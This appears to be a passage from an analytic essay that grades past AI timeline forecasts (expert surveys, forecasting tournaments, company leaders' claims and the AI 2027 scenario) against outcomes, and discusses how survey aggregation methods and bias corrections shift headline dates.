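AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, as one would expect if they were underestimating how long their own work would take. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered that explanation and two others. AGI researchers might know something that other researchers don't, or people who already expect AGI soon might be more likely to choose that specialty. She tried to work out what pattern of dates each explanation would produce, but the patterns were too similar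 to tell apart. The comparison also uses only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says that optimists probably choose to work on AGI more often, but that greater expertise is hard to rule out as the reason AGI researchers' forecasts are about two decades earlier than other researchers'. It estimates that any selection bias is probably no larger than this gap. But if the other researchers' forecasts are also too early, the AGI researchers' total error could be larger than the gap.

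People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* very roughly estimates the difference at less than ten years. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People who collect predictions can add to the bias. An early version of the collection included Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2029, but left out Mitch Kapor's side of the same bet, that it would not.

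Readers don't need to correct survey results for this second bias, because the respondents didn't volunteer. The first bias could still apply, since everyone surveyed chose to work on AI.

### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that, in aggregate, the respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years and a 10 percent chance within nine.

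The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay that would get high grades. These are the best test of AI researchers' forecasts from before 2022, because the questions were fairly specific and the answers included probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

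The two versions of the question should have produced matching answers but often didn't. The median respondent gave AI writing a Top 40 pop song an even chance within ten years when asked for a date, but a 27.5 percent chance when asked for the probability within ten years.

In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the milestones against the dates from the first version. Eleven had happened. He counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late, and found no consistent bias. The count depends a little on rounding, since two milestones arrived only a year after their dates.

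The result depends more on which version of the question one uses. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions, which moved most forecast dates later. The date for the history essay, for example, moved from 2023 to 2026, so that milestone, which Alexander graded as exactly on time, becomes three years early. With the averaged dates, at least eight milestones had come early by June 2023 and only four were late.

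*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), by a researcher at the research organization Rethink Priorities, tested the 1.5 multiplier directly. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

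| Dates used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Waits 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| As forecast | 0.21 |
| Waits divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |

Adding 50 percent to these forecasts to correct for a planning fallacy would have made them worse. However, the method was crude. If a milestone had a 10 percent chance after three years and a 50 percent chance after ten, the method used 10 percent for the whole time between, which understates what the researchers expected.

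### The milestones in late 2026

Alexander's even balance in 2023 was partly due to censoring. All six milestones that had come early had ten-year forecasts, and no ten-year forecast could be late until 2026. Those dates have now passed, and only four of the 32 milestones had later ones. The table regrades the 21 milestones that were still open in June 2023, using Alexander's dates.

| Milestone | Forecast | Grade in late 2026 |
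|---|---|---|
| Phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry | 2020 to 2022 | Late |
| Translating as well as an amateur, recognizing an object from one picture | 2023 to 2024 | About on time |
| Beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2024 | Probably late |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor, imitating a particular singer | 2026 | Probably early |
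| Playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes, assembling any Lego set | 2026 | Probably late |
| Learning a language from subtitled films, beating professionals at all Atari games, winning a 5-kilometer race, writing a Top 40 song, finding the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | Unclear |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Early |
| Proving theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Probably early |
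| Translating a newly discovered language from one document, writing a bestselling novel | 2036 and 2046 | Not yet due |

The first row is firm because those dates had already passed when Alexander found the tasks undone. The "probably" grades are more tentative because they rest on what laboratories have shown publicly, and a task can be feasible even if nobody has tried it. For example, no laboratory has much reason to teach a model a language from subtitled films. The nearest evidence on unfamiliar games is indirect. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, first finished the children's game Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps.

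The grade for the Putnam forecast is much more certain. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best student had scored 90. The researchers had expected this to take 35 years and it took about nine and a half, a ratio of 0.27. The theorem milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, routinely and without help, and whether that has happened is debatable. It will still count as early if a machine meets it within the next 39 years.

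Adding these grades to Alexander's gives ten early milestones and nine late ones, with five unclear. The split between early and late has barely changed since 2023, but the errors now differ much more in size. The Putnam milestone came about 25 years early, while none of the late ones can yet be more than about seven years late.

The direction of the errors also depends on the length of the forecast. Of the 13 milestones with forecasts shorter than ten years, none clearly arrived early and about half arrived late. Of the 15 with forecasts of exactly ten years, at least eight seem to have arrived in time, and as many as 13 may have. Unbiased median forecasts would produce about eight. The 35-year forecast for the Putnam competition was far too long, and the 50-year forecast for theorems probably was too.

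Amara's law could explain this pattern, but two other explanations are at least as good. First, researchers may misjudge difficulty in both directions, so some of the tasks they call easiest or hardest will only look that way. Second, most of the clearly late milestones involve games or robots, while the early ones mainly involve language, programming and mathematics, where large language models made rapid progress. Laboratories had little commercial reason to master Angry Birds, but they put enormous effort into those models after 2016.

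## AI forecasts made since 2022 and what happened

Most causes of the planning fallacy apply to company leaders, so the dates they announce for their own systems should usually be too early, while observers could err in either direction. Forecasts made since 2022 partly test this, because many gave probabilities or exact scores and AI has advanced quickly enough to settle some within months.

A large share of these forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. Forecasters usually predict the best score at a given date, which also implies when they expect a given score to be reached. Someone whose median forecast for the end of 2026 is 14 percent thinks there is an even chance that some system will have scored at least 14 percent by then. If a system scores 14 percent in 2025, it has reached that score early.

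### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

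Four of those questions were about what AI systems would achieve. Three concerned scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

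| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. If forecasters are well calibrated, the probabilities they give to results at least as good as the actual ones should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, but the superforecasters' were all 20.1 percent or lower. If the four questions were unrelated, a calibrated group would give four probabilities that low about once in 600 tries. But the same language models drove progress on all four, and if the results had moved together perfectly, it would happen one time in five.

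Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 (superforecasters) and $3.50 (experts). Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million (superforecasters) and 0.60 million (experts).

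The superforecasters answered both sets of questions, so a general habit of expecting slow progress can't explain their errors about AI. Differences in what the questions measured may explain part of the gap. For the AI questions, one good result from any laboratory was enough. The carbon question measured deployment, as the total captured by all the world's plants. Companies had to finance and build those plants, and construction projects of that kind tend to run late.

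The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. As a result, the experts made smaller errors about AI but larger ones about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. Expertise in a technology seems to have made people expect it sooner.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't show that extending a trend would have been the best way to forecast AI progress.

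### The expert panel

The institute has surveyed a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the project, which began with 339 experts. The panel makes short-term forecasts, and AI has already exceeded several of them.

In November and December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

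GPT-5.2's 33 percent score is less impressive than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. By this count, GPT-5.2 solved two more than those models had together. The experts were still far too cautious, but on such a small benchmark, a couple of correct answers can make a forecast look wrong by years.

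FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more than most panelists expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had predicted that reaching 32 percent would take 16 months, but it took at most four, so the duration ratio was 0.25 or less.

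The panel also underestimated task length, a measure developed by METR. When an April 2026 survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates that achievement to April, so some panelists may have been forecasting what a model could already do.

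Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as similar to one from 10 to 12 percent. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

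Neither mistake is an example of the planning fallacy. The first resembles regression toward the mean, and it would have helped Todd's forecast if the faster trend had not lasted.

### The biological anchors report

Before 2022 the most influential forecast of advanced AI was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biological reference points, or "anchors", such as the computing capacity of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Her median date was in the 2050s.

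It is too early to calculate a duration ratio for this forecast, but some of its assumptions can now be tested. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with data from 2020 to 2025. The key quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and a later model by Tom Davidson projected that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

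A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. If the requirement is *R* times what developers can manage today, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

log(*R*) / log(*g*)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, so *R* is 10¹². Counting from 2020, the wait is 21.6 years if *g* is 3.6, which gives about 2042, and 11.7 years if *g* is 10.7, which gives about 2032. The full models are more complicated but behave similarly. Davidson's model gave a median of 2043, and when John Crox put the real growth figures into it in 2025, it gave 2030.

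Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200 percent a year. She was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She based her estimate for algorithms mainly on a study of image recognition programs doing a task that was already easy, and later research found slower progress on such tasks than on hard ones. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined problems than they might on a general one.

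That adjustment was a reasonable precaution against optimism, but it made the forecast worse. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She also gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast, so her error was partly overconfidence.

### Problems that mathematicians couldn't solve

AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran another round of ESPAI, which its own *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. One question was when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. According to Todd, the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

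Less than two years after the forecast, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents showed how the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". The duration ratio is about 0.06, close to the ratio for Wilbur Wright's 50-year forecast for flight.

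A second prize problem was solved on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model, Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had taken the problem's age as a hint that no solution was close. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid.

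Loose wording can't explain a gap of 28 years, although some respondents in 2024 may have pictured an AI working alone, and people were involved in both proofs.

Other forecasters also expected it too late, though by less. LEAP's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help to, by 2040. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?*, a question opened in October 2024, was December 2035. That question has stricter conditions, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result, and only 17 people had answered it. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

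More surprisingly, some people building AI mathematicians also predicted dates that were too late. In 2024 Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of Harmonic, discussed their expectations in a podcast. A repost of it carries the headline *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, and adds the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. Both happened in roughly half the predicted time, though the word "may" makes these weak forecasts.

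OpenAI solved one of the problems, and Alpöge solved the other with Anthropic's model. The founders' own company solved neither, so they could have been too optimistic about their company and still have expected the field to take longer than it did.

### Company leaders on their own work

Todd's review of the previous 18 months found that company leaders were almost the only forecasters who had mostly been too optimistic, and only by a little. He suggests that a reader who took "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months, which corresponds to duration ratios between 1 and 3, would have done pretty well. This is a rule of thumb, not a statistic, but the planning fallacy would predict errors in the same direction.

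The best-known example is a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

If Amodei meant all the code that programmers write anywhere, he was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed. By the end of 2025, the ratio of elapsed time to the middle of his range, four and a half months, was already more than 2. An exact ratio would require measuring how much of the world's code AI writes, but most of the world's code is in private companies' files.

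On the narrower reading, Amodei's forecast was only slightly too early. In October 2025, seven months after making it, he said that it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That gives a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 1.6, or less if Anthropic had passed 90 percent before he mentioned it. But he was judging his own forecast, and he said the figure applied to many of Anthropic's teams, not evenly to all of them, so a stricter count would give a later date.

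The two readings also describe different kinds of event. Anthropic's engineers had the newest models and a strong reason to use them. Banks, hospitals and government offices would have to change how they work before AI could write 90 percent of all code, and no AI company controls deployment on that scale. Amodei may have forecast his own company's progress fairly well and then assumed everyone else would follow at the same speed.

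Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI Forecast Ledger marks that forecast as missed, as well as OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Amodei's forecast in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027" has a year left.

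By September 2026 the ledger had settled five forecasts, and only the forecast of gold at the mathematical olympiad had come true. This 20 percent hit rate is weak evidence of how well company leaders forecast in general, because the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions. Also, one of the four misses is Geoffrey Hinton's remark about AI replacing radiologists, which wasn't a leader's forecast about his own company's product.

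The grade for Altman's forecast is also debatable. Companies were using AI agents to write software in 2025, and some agents saved hours or days of work. The grade depends on whether "joined the workforce" means doing paid work or replacing an employee.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, then takes over AI research, and reaches superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but by then he and his co-authors were forecasting as observers. Many readers thought the scenario absurdly fast. It contained dozens of checkable figures.

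In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grades of the AI 2027 scenario, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted, and estimated that overall progress was about 65 percent as fast. They judged most of the predictions without measurable figures to be on schedule.

Progress at 65 percent of the expected pace takes 1/0.65, or 1.54, times as long as expected. This duration ratio is almost exactly the 1.5 in the survey example. In July 2026, new data raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent, which lowered the ratio to 1.33. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, a ratio between 1.1 and 1.4.

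The February figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions and averaged the groups. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. They preferred grouping, which made their predictions look less accurate.

Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on some measures and faster on others. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annual revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Task length kept pace with the authors' forecasting model, but not with a graph they had published, which contained an error. The scenario had the largest AI company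 earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

AI 2027 also gave 2027 as the most likely year, and its authors' medians were somewhat later. Even unbiased forecasts of the most likely date tend to be too early, so bias need not account for all of the shortfall.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one important measure, how much it speeds up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, a level *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given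 less than a 4 percent chance of that much speedup by then.

The estimate is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and near the bottom of that range AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times. The estimate also covers only one company and measures the speed of research, not finished results.

Still, it changed the forecasts of Kokotajlo and his coauthors considerably. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, would arrive before 2029. By November, he and all his coauthors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Within nine months, people grading the same scenario had gone from finding progress about a third slower than predicted to finding it ahead of schedule on the measure that matters most to the scenario's ending.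 This reversal shows that an early grade is a poor basis for correcting a long-range forecast.

### Forecasts that were about right

Some forecasters did not underestimate progress on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest invited its readers to predict AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people took part. Most were early in their careers, and half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI helped analyze the results.

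| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact. Progress was clearly faster than expected on two benchmarks and slower on one, so there is little sign of a general bias. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the starting scores on several benchmarks. This helped later respondents, but it also led them to overshoot on FrontierMath, where their median was about 10 points too high. The median before the announcement had been about 30 points too low.

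These respondents forecast FrontierMath far better than the LEAP panelists did, even though the panelists answered more than half a year later. Both groups were observers, so the difference probably came from who took part. Readers of an AI newsletter are more likely to have been following the recent trend and to have expected it to continue.

Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate overall. Three named members of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

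The AI Digest respondents were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents also gave ranges that should have contained the true revenue 80 percent of the time, and only 58 percent of them did. Their forecast of public concern was too high. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

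Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to cause no large change in national output or employment by now, and there has been none. A forecast of mass unemployment by 2026 based on the benchmark results would have been wrong. Forecasts of little change are easy to get right over short periods, though, because output and employment rarely change much in two years for any reason.

### Testing the prediction

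The table lists the forecasts for which at least a rough duration ratio can be calculated. When a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Problem of Millennium rank solved about 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025 | 0.25 or less |
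| Harmonic's founders, 2024 | Millennium problem by 2028 | September 2026 | About 0.5 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Measures of progress in 2025 | 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | 1.5, later 1.3 |
| Company leaders, in Todd's summary | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 90% of code in 3 to 6 months, at Anthropic | About 7 months, by his account | About 1.6 |
| Amodei, 2025 | The same, for all code | Not by end of 2025 | More than 2 |

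The evidence fits the prediction about leaders fairly well. Apart from Harmonic's founders, who were forecasting what anyone might achieve, leaders gave dates that were too early for work they were directing. The sample is tiny, however, and critics have searched leaders' statements for failures far more thoroughly than for successes.

Observers mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, but probably not because they were observers. The same superforecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in hydrogen. Observers also wrote *AI 2027*, and the quantities it forecast for 2025 advanced more slowly overall than predicted.

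The two groups also forecast different kinds of events. Observers mostly forecast benchmark results and mathematical proofs, where one success anywhere is enough. The leaders' failed forecasts were mostly about AI doing ordinary work, such as writing everyone's code or joining the workforce. If AI gets good at tests faster than businesses learn to use it, even an unbiased group could look too cautious on the first kind and too bold on the second. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation, because it depends on real customers and observers underestimated it too.

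The forecasts also differ in how far ahead they look. Leaders tend to talk about the next few months, while the researchers' date for a Millennium problem was three decades away. Short and long forecasts in the 2016 survey also tended to err in opposite directions. Leaders and observers would need to forecast the same events at the same time to separate the effect of the forecaster's role from that of the forecast's length.

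Prize-winning mathematics comes closest to such a comparison. Harmonic's founders named 2028, the Metaculus forecasters 2035 and the surveyed researchers 2054. As expected, the people doing the work gave the earliest date, which fits the tutorial experiment. But all three dates were too late, so theirs was the closest.

Nearly all these results also come from one period in which progress sped up. A forecaster who extended the slower trend from before 2024 would have expected gains in programming, mathematics and revenue later than they came, so these errors may all come from that one mistake. If progress slows, for example because spending on computers levels off, the same forecasters could soon look too optimistic.

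Open Philanthropy analyzed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, held before the recent AI boom, and found that forecasters were already underestimating progress on benchmarks. But they overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and to a lesser extent economic indicators.

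## Adjusting an AI timeline survey

Each respondent to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gives three numbers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The survey team combines thousands of these numbers into one curve and reads off the year that newspapers quote. Choices made along the way can move that year by decades, so a reader needs to understand them before correcting for bias.

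### From three answers to one curve

Katja Grace has led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method. The October 2023 round is the most useful for testing corrections, because Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed its raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and worked out how much each step of the analysis matters.

In that round, 1,714 researchers answered the question about HLMI. They had to judge when it would be feasible, not when people would adopt it, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their dates leave out delays from a world war, for example. Including that risk would mean adding some time, whether or not the respondents are biased.

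As in 2016, the survey team randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of the question. Half said when the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve that rises toward 100 percent over time.

The team then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves year by year. If three respondents' curves show a 5, 10 and 75 percent chance of HLMI by 2040, the combined curve shows 30 percent. The headline date is the year the combined curve reaches 50 percent.

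Averaging the years instead would let a few enormous answers distort the result. Among respondents who gave years, the median answer for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the average was 1,310.

The combined curve for 2023 reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. The 50 percent date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but in 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Changes to the survey are unlikely to explain the jump. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier rounds. The team invited researchers from more conferences and journals, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the added researchers' opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two conferences.

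Another 774 respondents, asked about occupations instead of tasks, estimated when machines could do every human job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP expert panel more recently, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform top experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That should be easier to achieve than HLMI, which includes physical work and must be cheaper than people, yet the panel's date is three years later. A newer survey therefore need not give an earlier date, even after two and a half years of rapid progress. But the two surveys questioned different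 people, so the later date doesn't show that experts became more cautious after 2023.

### How much the method moves the date

The table shows five dates for a 50 percent chance, all from the answers AI Impacts collected in October 2023. The last column divides each wait by the headline result of 24 years, which gives a ratio to compare with a bias correction.

| Answers used | Date | Wait | Compared with headline |
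|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents who gave years | 2040 | 17 years | 0.7 |
| HLMI, all respondents | 2047 | 24 years | 1.0 |
| HLMI, respondents who gave probabilities | 2057 | 34 years | 1.4 |
| HLMI and occupations pooled | 2073 | 50 years | 2.1 |
| Occupations only | 2116 | 93 years | 3.9 |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of two, although respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question. Respondents who gave years typically gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while those who gave a probability for the same 20 years typically answered 30 percent. Lengthening the first group's wait by half to correct for optimism gives 2049 (25.5 years), which is almost the same as the uncorrected headline date.

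The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger and harder to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The survey team doesn't know why the dates are so far apart. Respondents to the occupation question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Having just thought about the jobs hardest to automate, they may have seen more obstacles than people who considered "every task" in the abstract.

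Adamczewski treated the two questions as different wordings of the same one and pooled the answers with equal weight, which gave 2073. He was moderately confident that pooling was an improvement, partly because readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

Curve fitting has very little effect on the combined result. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through every point exactly, the result barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable. However, a gamma curve often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some fits are terrible. One person gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 percent.

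How people's forecasts are combined matters more, though mainly for the early and late parts of the curve. In the example with chances of 5, 10 and 75 percent by 2040, the average is 30 percent but the median is 10. For a distant year, the three chances might be 40, 95 and 99 percent, which makes the median higher than the average. A curve made from medians therefore starts lower and finishes higher than one made from averages. Adamczewski's pooled curve, which uses medians, rises from 20 to 80 percent between 2048 and 2103, while the published HLMI curve does so between 2031 and 2110. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was better.

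A plain average also barely changes when the low answers get even lower. Forecasts of 1 and 10 percent average 5.5 percent, while forecasts of 0.1 and 10 percent average 5.05 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 3.2 and 1.0 percent. Adamczewski couldn't use that method because many respondents answered 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer can override all the others.

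None of these methods removes the disagreement among respondents. In the pooled data, a quarter of them put the chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

### Reference class forecasting in public works

Planners of roads and railways use reference classes of similar past projects to correct their estimates. They sort those projects' ratios of actual to estimated time or cost from lowest to highest, decide how much risk of an overrun they can accept, and raise the new estimate enough to keep the risk at that level.

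Suppose ten earlier tunnels had duration ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.1, and engineers estimate that the next one will take eight years. A planner who accepts a 50 percent risk of lateness uses 1.25, midway between the fifth and sixth ratios, and plans for ten years. A planner who accepts only a 20 percent risk uses 1.6, which two of the ten tunnels exceeded, and plans for 12.8 years.

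According to Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper on the procedure, planners of British railways should add 40 percent to their cost estimate if they would accept an even chance of going over budget, and 57 percent if they would accept a one-in-five chance.

Only the first of those figures corrects a bias. The other 17 percentage points are a safety margin, which belongs in a survey correction only if the reader wants one. The margin might also need to guard against early arrival instead. Railway planners guard against lateness because delays disrupt budgets, but a government preparing for HLMI may have more to lose if it arrives early, in which case it would plan for a date before the corrected median.

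### A worked correction of the 2047 date

For a survey, the same procedure fits in one line:

log(actual) = log(forecast) + *b* + error

Both times run from the day of the survey. Averaging the logarithms of past duration ratios gives an estimate of the bias, *b*. The error covers everything that makes one case differ from the average. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the forecast errors for a technology that takes twice as long as forecast and one that takes half as long are equally large, in opposite directions.

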